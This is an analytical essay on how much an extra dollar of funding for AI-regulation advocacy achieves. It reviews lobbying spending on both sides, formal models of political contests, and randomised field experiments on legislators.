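# Estimating the marginal returns to funding advocacy for AI regulation

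## The question a funder faces, and the money now in AI policy

Advocacy for AI regulation is organised work to get governments to adopt, strengthen or enforce rules on artificial intelligence. Companies, trade groups and some nonprofits do the same kind of work to prevent or weaken such rules, or to replace state rules with national ones. Spending on both sides has grown quickly in the United States since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Political scientists and economists have studied the effects of political spending for decades, but mostly in other fields, such as tobacco, guns, energy and taxes.

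A foundation with another million dollars to give could fund a group that lobbies Congress on AI, a group that runs advertisements about AI, or something unrelated. The choice should depend on the marginal return of each option, meaning the change in outcome that the next dollar produces. Groups more often report something closer to an average return, which is their total achievements divided by their total spending.

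Average and marginal returns can differ a lot. Suppose a group spends $4 million a year supporting a single bill. The bill would have a 10% chance of passing without that spending (the counterfactual) and has an 18% chance with it, so the average return is two percentage points per million dollars. A foundation then gives the group another $1 million. Because the group has already hired its best lobbyists and met the lawmakers most open to persuasion, the new money raises the chance only to 18.5%. The marginal return is half a percentage point, a quarter of the average. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. The marginal return can also exceed the average, for instance when a group is too small to follow all the committees that handle its bill and one more hire would let it do so.

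The estimate also depends on what other donors would have given. If a second foundation would have given the group $600,000 had the first given nothing, the first foundation's $1 million adds only $400,000 to the budget. The bill's chance of passing then rises by about 0.2 percentage points, so the grant has about a one-in-500 chance of changing the result.

### From a dollar to an outcome

Several steps lie between a gift and a change in the world, and researchers have studied some of them far more than others.

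| Step | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or advertising | The group hires people or buys airtime | Lobbying disclosures, tax returns |
| Access | A lawmaker or aide takes a meeting or reads a briefing | Randomised experiments on legislators |
| Position | The lawmaker comes to favour or oppose a measure | Randomised experiments, public statements |
| Vote | The lawmaker votes in committee or on the floor | Some randomised experiments; studies of election spending, which can change who holds the seat |
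| Enacted law | The measure passes and survives any veto | Lobbying records, natural experiments, histories of gun, climate and AI bills |
| Enforcement | An agency writes rules, inspects and fines | Mostly case histories |
| Effect in the world | Companies or the public behave differently | Tobacco campaigns, where researchers can compare smoking across states |

In the table, "natural experiment" means that outside events change funding or access for some and not others, almost as if by chance.

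The half point in the invented example might break down as follows. The extra staff meet 40 undecided lawmakers, and two change their position. The bill has a one in five chance of reaching a floor vote, and if it does, there is a one in 40 chance that two votes decide it. Multiplying those odds gives one in 200, or half a percentage point. If the agency in charge enforces such laws only half the time, the chance of an enforced law rises by a quarter of a point. Researchers can establish by experiment that two lawmakers in 40 changed their minds, but they can't use the same experiment to estimate the other odds, which depend on party leaders and on how closely the chamber divides.

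Studies of lobbying records have a different weakness. They often measure the private return, which is what a company gained per dollar it spent, for example through a tax saving or a government contract. A foundation that backs AI rules gets no money back. It needs to know the policy effect, which is how much its spending changes a law's content or the probability that the law passes. A company can earn a large private return from a tiny policy effect if enough money is at stake.

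### The tools and the legal forms

Advocates on either side use much the same tools. Lobbying is direct communication with lawmakers, their staff or officials to influence a decision. Public campaigns try to reach voters through advertising and the press. On the industry side, for example, Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Policy researchers draft proposals and supply lobbyists with arguments. Organisers mobilise constituents to call, write to or visit their representatives. Election spending acts earlier, by affecting who holds office.

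US tax and election law determines which tools each type of organisation may use. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct gifts to it, but it may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. A charity that opts for the tax code's spending test may put 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending into lobbying and a shrinking share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Nonpartisan research does not count towards this limit, which is one reason so much policy work takes that form. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and may do some election work if that is not its main activity. Gifts to it are not deductible, and it need not name its donors publicly. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must disclose its donors, but these can include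 a 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its own.

Because of the tax difference, a gift to a 501(c)(3) costs a donor less than an equal gift to a 501(c)(4). A donor with an income of $10 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) can deduct $950,000 of it, because gifts now count only above 0.5% of income, and saves 35% of that in federal tax. The gift costs the donor $667,500. At the same cost, the donor could give only $667,500 to a 501(c)(4), so each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) has to achieve about one and a half times as much to match a dollar given to the 501(c)(3). Private foundations pay little tax anyway, but they may not earmark grants for lobbying, and they take on extra paperwork when they give to a 501(c)(4).

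### What industry spends

Most of the reliable figures on American lobbying come from quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains who has to file. A person counts as a client's lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. In a quarter, a lobbying firm need not register a client who pays it $3,500 or less, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it expects to spend no more than $16,000 on lobbying. The Act does not cover state lobbying, which is a large gap for AI because 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025, according to the legislative tracking service Legis1.

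The information lobbyists report seems sound. From a random sample of 101 reports, the auditors estimate that filers can document the income or expenses in 94% of all reports. Congress does not ask the auditors to look for people who should have registered and did not.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed spending about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Meta disclosed spending $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

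Sources disagree on these numbers. POGO puts the growth since the second quarter at 23%, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports only $4.4 million for the same quarter ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI). The gap may come from counting an outside lobbying firm's fees twice, once from the firm's report and again from the client's, but it could have another cause.

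Any total for lobbying on AI is an estimate. The disclosure form has no category for AI, so lobbyists write it in under a broader heading, and they don't have to divide a fee among issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports, from a keyword search of the filings, that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure is partly inflated, because the fees also paid for work on other subjects and the keywords included "internet of things" and "robotics". It also leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists and strategic advice that isn't disclosed. AI lobbying is also no longer clearly separate from other lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that Greta Joynes, who chairs the telecommunications and technology practice at the lobbying firm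 Brownstein, said every one of its clients is interested in the future of AI.

Head counts have the same problem. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI rules, found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022, but the count includes anyone who mentioned the subject even once. The report counted each lobbyist once per client, and attributed 82% of these lobbyist-client pairs to companies and trade groups and 18% to unions, universities, advocacy groups and similar organisations.

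Not all of that 82% is opposed to regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government found. Anthropic lobbies on AI safety standards and export controls, among other issues, and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors. This election money also came from donors who disagree about regulation.

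### What groups for stronger rules spend

Public financial information is sparser on this side, because a nonprofit's main public record is a yearly tax return that can appear many months after the year it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) in Washington, is among the better documented groups. Its revenue rose from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. ARI reported expenses of $2,592,128 in its 2024 tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces. It told the U.S. Senate (2024) that in the third quarter of 2024 it spent $230,000 on lobbying as legally defined. If that quarter was typical, lobbying made up about a third of the year's expenses.

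The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another 501(c)(4), reported $310,000 of lobbying in 2025. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies, together with their trade associations, spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, a political reform group. At that pace they would spend $80 million in a year, about 260 times the Action Fund's figure. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance on AI, since the companies also lobbied on antitrust, privacy, taxes and much else, and the Action Fund is one group among several. OpenAI, whose lobbying is mostly about AI, spent $2.99 million in 2025, about ten times the Action Fund's figure.

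The largest sum on this side came from Anthropic, an AI company. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The gift is nearly four times ARI's 2024 revenue.

Otherwise, a few philanthropies supply much of the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action among its supporters, and says it takes nothing from industry. Coefficient Giving, under its former name Open Philanthropy, recommended $3 million to ARI over two years, a sum equal to 58% of the group's 2024 revenue. When one funder gives that much, the effect of a new donor's money depends partly on what the large funder would have done anyway. Humanity AI is a broader pool. Partnership on AI, one of its grantees, describes it as a $500 million, five-year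 initiative, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy names the Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Packard foundations among its members. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, but the intended recipients include artists, academics and journalists, and the share that will reach policy advocacy is unknown.

### Why measurement is hard

POGO cites a list of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, but Congress has enacted very little on AI, so there are few outcomes to compare with the spending. Each bill that advances does so for many reasons, such as a scandal, an election, a committee chair's ambitions or a shift in the polls. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that AI companies are spending record sums because the public is demanding regulation. If Steinhauser is right, industry spending rises when rules become more likely, and a simple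 comparison of spending with outcomes would make lobbying against regulation look useless or even counterproductive. The same comparison can overstate the effect of supporters' spending, because advocacy groups put their staff on the bills they expect to win. A group that joined only campaigns already close to victory would have an excellent record even if it had changed no votes.

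## Models of political influence: when an extra dollar should matter

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spend so little money on American politics. Campaign spending came to about $200 million, while hundreds of billions depended on federal budgets and regulations. If donations bought favourable policy, donors were passing up huge profits. Several answers to this question, which economists call Tullock's puzzle, suggest that political money is not a bargain, though a funder could take the puzzle itself as a sign that it is.

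### Tullock's puzzle

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same gap in the 2000 elections, when candidates, parties and groups raised $3 billion and the federal government spent $2 trillion. From an estimate of how contributions affected votes on the 1985 farm bill, they calculated that $192,000 from the sugar industry had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If donations reliably earned such returns, every industry should donate heavily, but 40% of the 500 largest companies had no political action committee (PAC), through which a company collects and gives donations, and only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were near the legal limit. Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, made the same point about lobbying, noting that Americans bought nearly half a trillion dollars' worth of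 new vehicles in 2019, while the car industry spent $70 million on lobbying.

The simplest answer is that political donations buy little influence. Ansolabehere and his co-authors reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC money and votes in Congress, and about three in four estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donations are a form of participation, like giving to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, and presidential campaign spending had stayed at roughly the same share of national income since 1912, even as the government grew. These figures predate super PACs, so very large donors now give a higher share of the total.

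Free riding is another possible answer. Every sugar producer gains from the subsidy, including those who gave nothing, so each gives too little. Influence may also leave little trace in spending records. In a model by Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, an agency that expects heavy industry pressure proposes a weaker rule from the start, so the industry may get what it wants without lobbying. Langtry (2024), in *Inside the West Wing*, models a government that avoids some fights by trading concessions for help elsewhere. In his example, the Obama administration dropped provisions for re-importing cheaper medicines, and drug companies paid for advertisements supporting the wider Affordable Care Act. Looking only at lobbying on re-importation would miss most of what the industry gave.

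The puzzle also mixes up average and marginal returns. The sugar figure is an average, but a company decides whether to spend more based on the marginal return. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a bill. It should keep spending as long as another $1 million raises the bill's chances by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it stops, it presumably thinks the next million would do less than that. If the company would get only a fifth of its industry's gain, it would stop at 0.5 points, so free riding leaves better opportunities unused. Karam Kang's estimates for energy lobbying, which show small effects on a bill's chances and large private returns, fit this picture. A donor who thinks the same law is worth $10 billion to the public would value a 0.1-point increase in its chances at $10 million, and could reasonably go on spending long after the company had stopped.

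### The contest model

Tullock later proposed the formula that economists still use most often for this kind of struggle. If supporters spend x and opponents spend y, the bill passes with probability

p = x / (x + y)

Suppose a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of total spending, and opponents spend $50 million. If supporters spend $10 million, the chance is 10 in 60, or 16.7%. Another $1 million raises it to 11 in 61, or 18.0%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. The same $1 million adds 0.5 points if supporters already have $50 million, and 0.2 if they have $100 million. For small gifts, the gain in probability per extra million is roughly (1 − p) divided by total spending in millions, where p is the current chance of passing, so an extra dollar adds most when a side is far behind and total spending is low.

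These gains assume that opponents don't react. The extra $1 million raises supporters' spending by 10%. If opponents also raise theirs by 10%, or $5 million, the odds are 11 in 66, which is 16.7% again. Matching dollar for dollar hurts the smaller side much less. Opponents then spend $51 million, the odds are 11 in 62, and supporters keep 1.1 of their 1.4 percentage points.

An opponent who weighs costs against benefits would do something in between. Suppose the bill would cost an industry $360 million. If supporters spend x million dollars, the industry's best reply is to spend √(360x) − x million, which is $50 million when supporters spend $10 million. If supporters spend $11 million, the best reply rises to about $51.9 million, and the supporters' gain from the extra $1 million falls to 0.8 points. The industry's best reply rises until supporters spend $90 million and then shrinks, because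 additional spending is no longer worth the cost. Langtry notes that this rise and fall is a standard feature of the model.

Real opponents may spend more than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed laboratory games of this type and found that the median group of players spent 72% more than predicted, the reverse of Tullock's puzzle. Spending also depends on who can commit first. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987), a favourite who can commit money in advance spends more than it otherwise would, and an underdog who can do so spends less. An industry that announces a large fund early may be acting on this logic.

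The formula also assumes that a dollar is equally effective on either side. Blocking a bill may be easier than passing one, since opponents need to win at only one stage. Meng and Rode found that companies expecting to lose from a US climate bill lobbied more effectively than companies expecting to gain. Lerner is 70% confident that, in general, lobbying against a proposal achieves more per dollar than lobbying for it. If opponents' dollars count double in the example, the bill's chance of passing starts at 9.1% and the extra $1 million adds 0.8 percentage points.

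### Forces that money does not move

In the basic formula, a bill with no money behind it has no chance, and a bill with $1 behind it and nothing against it is certain to pass. Neither is true of Congress. Lawmakers also respond to their party, to public opinion and to events such as scandals or accidents. A simple way to include these forces is to give each side a fixed weight F, as if it had already spent that much:

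p = (x + F) / (x + y + 2F)

In *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, Amegashie (2006) studied a formula of this type as a way of separating luck from effort.

With F at $200 million, $10 million for the bill and $50 million against it, the bill has a 45.7% chance. Another $1 million for the bill raises that to 45.8%, a gain of 0.12 points, which is less than a tenth of the 1.4 points in the version without F. At the same spending levels, the gain is 0.39 points if F is $50 million and 0.025 points if F is $1 billion. When F is large compared with the spending, the gain per dollar is close to 1/(4F), and the spending levels hardly matter. Any estimate of a grant's effect therefore assumes a value for F, whether or not it is stated, and a disagreement about F can easily outweigh every other disagreement about the grant.

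In this model, if the larger side responds to the gift in proportion, by adding $5 million, supporters end up 0.37 points worse off than before the gift, because the opponents' $5 million has more effect than the supporters' $1 million. But an opponent has little reason to add that much. An industry whose best choice was originally $50 million would add only about $90,000 in response.

No one has measured F for a bill, but the figures on PAC money give a crude sense of its size. Ansolabehere and his co-authors used the US Chamber of Commerce's scores, from 0 to 100, for how often House members vote its way. In the version of their analysis that found the largest effect of money, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. At that rate, matching the effect of a change of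 party would take about $900,000 for one seat and about $196 million for the 218 members of a House majority. The votes date from 1978 to 1994 and the money was donations rather than lobbying, so the closeness to $200 million is a coincidence. The true figure could be much larger, since the effect of money disappeared when the researchers compared each member's scores with the same member's scores at other times.

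The two fixed weights can also differ, and the weight for inaction is usually larger because most bills die without a vote. If the same $400 million is split into $40 million for the bill and $360 million against it, the bill has an 11% chance of passing, and another $1 million adds 0.19 percentage points. That gain is larger than in the even contest only because this formula gives the side that is behind the higher return on each dollar, an assumption that other models drop.

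### Thresholds

A group may have to reach a certain size before anyone in Congress notices it. A lobbyist who visits an office once a year and cannot answer an aide's question the afternoon before a committee vote may have no effect. If so, the first dollars have no effect, later dollars have a large one, and marginal returns fall only after that.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed how small changes to the formula produce this shape. One is to raise both sides' spending to a power m before comparing them. If m is 1 or less, returns fall from the first dollar. If m is 2, they rise until the supporters' side has a 25% chance, which against $50 million happens at about $29 million. His other version depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio:

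p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k sets how much a lead in spending counts, and the return to each extra dollar rises until the two sides spend the same amount. With k at 0.04 and spending in millions, a side that spends $10 million against $50 million has a 17% chance of winning, just as in Tullock's formula, but the next dollar has a quite different effect. The table shows how many percentage points another $1 million adds when opponents spend $50 million.

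| Already spent for the bill | Ratio model | Ratio model with F = $200M | Difference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| $50M | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| $100M | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

A funder should look for the most badly outspent cause under the ratio model, but for causes that are close to even under the difference model. In the difference model, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, about 12% here, and a side with much less at stake may do best to spend nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values winning four times as highly as the other, and the other side's best choice is to spend nothing and accept a 6.7% chance of winning.

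It is hard to tell from past results which model is right. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya write in *Contest Functions* that the main versions are practically indistinguishable in data, even in sports, where researchers have hundreds of games with clear winners. Effort is hard to observe, and it changes with the score. In a study of professional basketball, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. Lobbyists also ease off on bills that look safe or hopeless, and there are far fewer comparable contests in a legislature than in a basketball season.

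These curves also describe a whole side's spending, but each group may have its own threshold for being heard. A new group that joins a $30 million coalition could still waste its first $300,000 if no congressional office knows its staff. The same money might do more as a grant to a coalition member that offices already call.

### What lobbyists do with the money

Contest models don't explain how money turns into influence. One old theory is that groups trade campaign donations for votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, found the evidence for it mixed and the prices implausible. One careful estimate is that farm PACs won votes on the 1985 farm bill by donating only $180 more during the debate. The theory also cannot explain why congressional offices consult research groups and think tanks that have no PAC and few members.

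Hall and Deardorff set out to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which had puzzled scholars for decades. They argued that lobbying is a subsidy. A lawmaker's office wants progress on many issues but is short of staff time, and lobbyists supply research, draft amendments, speeches and counts of likely votes. This help doesn't change the lawmaker's opinions, but it lets the office get more done on the lobbyist's issue.

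Suppose a lobbyist's research saves an office 100 hours. The office will tend to spread those hours across its priorities in the usual proportions, so an office that gives 5% of its effort to AI will spend five more hours on it, and one that gives 30% will spend 30. This is a reason to help the strongest allies first. But an office often has to put in some of its own time to benefit from the help, as when a lobbyist suggests an amendment and an aide has to put other work aside to develop it. Hall and Deardorff compared this to a matching grant. Committee chairs and party leaders are especially good allies because they control schedules and have more staff.

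This is the most hopeful theory of lobbying for a new, small and outspent cause. The group doesn't need donations to offer or a large membership. It also doesn't have to compete with its opponents for the same aide's attention, because they are busy helping other offices. Its first few skilled staff should have a high return, which should fall once the friendly offices have no more time to work with them. But if no lawmaker already cares about the issue, the group has no office to help. A larger industry can also subsidise more offices, which is why Hall and Deardorff did not expect public interest groups to cancel out business lobbying.

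*The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (Shum 2025) models a backer who must compensate two politicians for supporting a policy away from their own positions. If the politicians sit a quarter and three quarters of the way along the political scale, and the compensation they require rises in proportion to the policy's distance from them, a backer at either extreme must pay three times as much as one in the middle. By this logic, advocates who ask for a modest reporting rule will get more from each dollar than those who ask for something few lawmakers have considered.

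Other researchers treat lobbying as a way of giving lawmakers information. Lobbyists know more than lawmakers about what a bill would do or what voters think of it. Because lobbyists have reasons to slant what they say, lawmakers discount what they hear, and groups with a record of accuracy have an advantage. Groll and O'Halloran add that policymakers have little time to check claims, so groups compete for access and may use donations to get it. For a new cause on an unfamiliar subject, the first credible briefing should matter far more than the tenth. But a new group has no reputation, and building one takes longer than doing research. Hall and Deardorff doubted that lobbying often changes minds. In their view, direct lobbying to persuade a lawmaker makes sense only when the lawmaker has weak views, a public vote is likely to decide the matter and the result is in doubt.

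Austen-Smith and Wright's *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) gave a different explanation for why groups visit friendly lawmakers. Groups lobby their allies to stop the other side from winning them over, and both sides concentrate on lawmakers who are close to undecided. If so, a small cause would get the best return from visiting wavering supporters soon after industry lobbyists have seen them. Its own spending would also provoke a response, so it might do best while opponents still think it harmless. The theory is weakest in predicting whom groups lobby. It implies that lobbyists would leave their firmest allies alone, but Hall and Deardorff cited surveys and interviews in which lobbyists concentrated on those allies.

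### Why low salience favours lobbyists

All of these effects should be larger when salience is low, meaning that the public and lawmakers give an issue little attention. Lerner describes a 1986 model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger in which the amount a group must offer for a lawmaker's help depends on the voters back home. The group has to offer a lot if voters would object, to make up for the support the lawmaker would lose, but only a little if voters are uninformed or indifferent. Lerner is 65% confident that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't following.

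In the contest model, low salience means a small F. Suppose a technical clause in a spending bill has a fixed weight F of $5 million on each side, with $500,000 spent for it and $2 million against. Another $1 million in support raises its chances from 44% to 48%, about 35 times the gain in the $200 million case. But opponents' spending also has more effect when F is small, and an industry with dozens of lobbyists on staff is more likely to notice the clause in time.

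An outspent cause that has public opinion on its side may therefore do better by drawing attention to the issue. Hall and Deardorff's example is a campaign that teaches parents how air pollution affects children with asthma. A lawmaker who already wants cleaner air will work harder for it, and one in the middle may switch sides. A committed opponent will probably still vote no, but may do less to block the bill. Such a campaign works by changing influences on lawmakers other than lobbying spending. If it succeeds, the next dollar the group spends on its own lobbyists will have less effect than before.

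## Randomised experiments on legislators

Lobbyists mostly visit lawmakers who already agree with them, so a lawmaker's support after a meeting is weak evidence that the meeting changed anything. Some political scientists have avoided this problem by persuading lobbyists and advocacy groups to choose at random which lawmakers to contact. The lawmakers not chosen then show what would have happened without the contact. Most of these experiments took place in state legislatures, which together have more than 7,000 members, compared with 535 in Congress.

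### Briefings from lobbyists and staff

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists in two unnamed state legislatures. In four experiments between March 2016 and March 2018, the lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators research on bills and budget items already under consideration.

The first experiment took place in the lower house of a southern state, where legislators had few staff. The lobbyist was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature and who interviewed its members on a public access television show. The researchers randomly assigned 81 of the 99 members to this advocate, to a staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus (a group of members interested in veterans' issues) or to neither. For each legislator due a briefing, they randomly selected four of 16 veterans' bills to cover.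 The advocate and the staffer gave the same information in face-to-face meetings. The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

The outcome was cosponsorship, which means publicly signing on to a bill as a supporter. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the advocate had briefed them on, 26.7% of those the staffer had briefed them on, and 16.3% of the rest. On these raw figures, the advocate's briefings did not raise support, and the staffer's raised it by about 10 percentage points.

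Much of the staffer's apparent 10-point effect was due to chance, because two bills that were already popular came up unusually often in the staffer's draw. Suppose legislators cosponsor one bill 60% of the time and every other bill 10% of the time. If the popular bill makes up 20% of the staffer's briefings but only 6% of the comparison group, the staffer's rate will be 20% and the comparison rate 13%, even if the briefings have no effect. Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing legislators only on the same bill. The staffer's effect then fell to 4.0 points, and the advocate's went from −2.8 to −1.2.

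The staffer's estimate has a standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, of 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −2.1 to 10.1 points. This experiment therefore can't establish on its own that the staffer had any effect. The gap between the staffer and the advocate is 5.2 points, with an interval of about −2 to 13. This is weak evidence for Camp and colleagues' suggestion that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates, though the suggestion may be true.

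Better evidence comes from the year before, when the same staffer briefed members of the same house. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) found that briefings raised cosponsorship by 60% over its usual rate. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives a fuller account, covering 76 legislators and 16 veterans' bills. The staffer briefed each legislator on four bills chosen at random, which gave 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjustment, the gain was 5.0 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 8.4. Camp and colleagues' later estimate of 4.0 agrees with this. The top of the advocate's interval is 2.9 points, which rules out an effect as large as the staffer's.

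The briefings were critical of one bill, which contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who heard the briefing were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had fixed the error by the time of the vote. Zelizer cautions against generalising from a single bill picked out afterwards. Still, the result suggests why a caucus staffer might have more credibility than a lobbyist, who has little reason to point out the flaws in a client's bill.

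Zelizer, one of the researchers, apparently gave the briefings that worked in both experiments. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, an interview by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zelizer described holding the meetings personally on behalf of the caucus, and Camp and colleagues used the same staffer. Zelizer may have been an unusually good briefer, so an advocacy group that hired an average policy analyst to do the same job might get smaller effects.

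Camp and colleagues' other three experiments took place in a northern legislature with well-paid, full-time members. The lobbyists worked for colleges and wanted money for student aid and campus construction. Legislators don't cosponsor or vote on individual budget lines, so the outcome was whether they tweeted their support.

| Experiment | Support without the lobbyist's material | Support with it | Adjusted effect (points) | 95% interval |
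|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern house, 2016: meetings with a citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Northern legislature, 2016: report emailed by a college's lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| Northern legislature, 2017: same lobbyist, report emailed and posted | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| Northern legislature, 2018: email from the president of a college association | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | Not calculable |

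The percentages for the northern legislature are based on very few tweets, about nine in 2016 and twelve in 2017, from more than 200 legislators each year. Legislators who received the report in both years tweeted 1.2% of the time and those who received it in neither 2.4%, a difference of one tweet. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the one-page report to only some of them, so those two experiments tested the report, not the request. In 2018 the control group heard nothing from the association's president, and nobody in either group tweeted. With no tweets from 96 legislators, the true response rate could still be as high as 3%.

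### Meals and donors

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) randomly divided all of California's state legislators into three groups. A lobbying firm asked one group for meetings in their Capitol offices, asked another for meetings in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy on social media. Legislators in the restaurant group supported it more often than the others, and office meetings had no detectable effect.

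*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, reports an effect of more than 25 percentage points, but Camp and colleagues cite 12 points for the same study. The smaller figure may be the average over everyone the firm invited, and the larger one the effect on those who came. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and 12 points is roughly five people. One of the researchers is also a partner in a lobbying firm, K Street Consulting. The meals worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's. Zelizer found the same pattern with the staff briefings, which persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not the others. Both results fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help their allies do more and rarely convert opponents.

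Advocates first have to get a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied access in the US House with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 representatives from one party and asked each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails called these members "active political donors" in a random third of the offices and "concerned constituents" in the rest.

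The offices were about equally likely to grant some kind of meeting to donors (48%) and constituents (43%), and chance could easily produce that gap. But the donors met more senior people. Eight of 64 offices (12.5%) offered them the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three of 127 (2.4%) for the constituents. If the word "donors" had made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than one time in a hundred, although its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 points. For representatives alone, the figures were 7.8% and 2.4%, and chance is harder to rule out (p = .07).

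The senior meetings had no visible effect on the bill. Nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman say they can infer little about the effect from so few cosponsors. They varied only what the emails disclosed, so their experiment can't show how much access a new donation would buy. A group can copy the method almost for free if its supporters already give to campaigns, but not otherwise.

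### Messages from constituents

The largest effects on actual votes come from experiments in which voters contacted their own legislators. Daniel Bergan's 2009 study in New Hampshire found that about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may have been more than most of them received on any subject.

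Bergan later worked with Rick Cole on a campaign for a Michigan bill that required schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes how a consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed straight to the legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none, whatever their party and however competitive their district.

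If 22 calls move a legislator by 12 points, each call adds about half a point on average, but raising the number of calls from 22 to 65 made no detectable difference. This is the clearest evidence of diminishing returns in any of these experiments, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest gain from the extra calls. Money for a second wave of calls might have done more good on another bill.

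An experiment by Alan Yan (2020) compared phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. According to Camp and colleagues, the staff's calls did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did.

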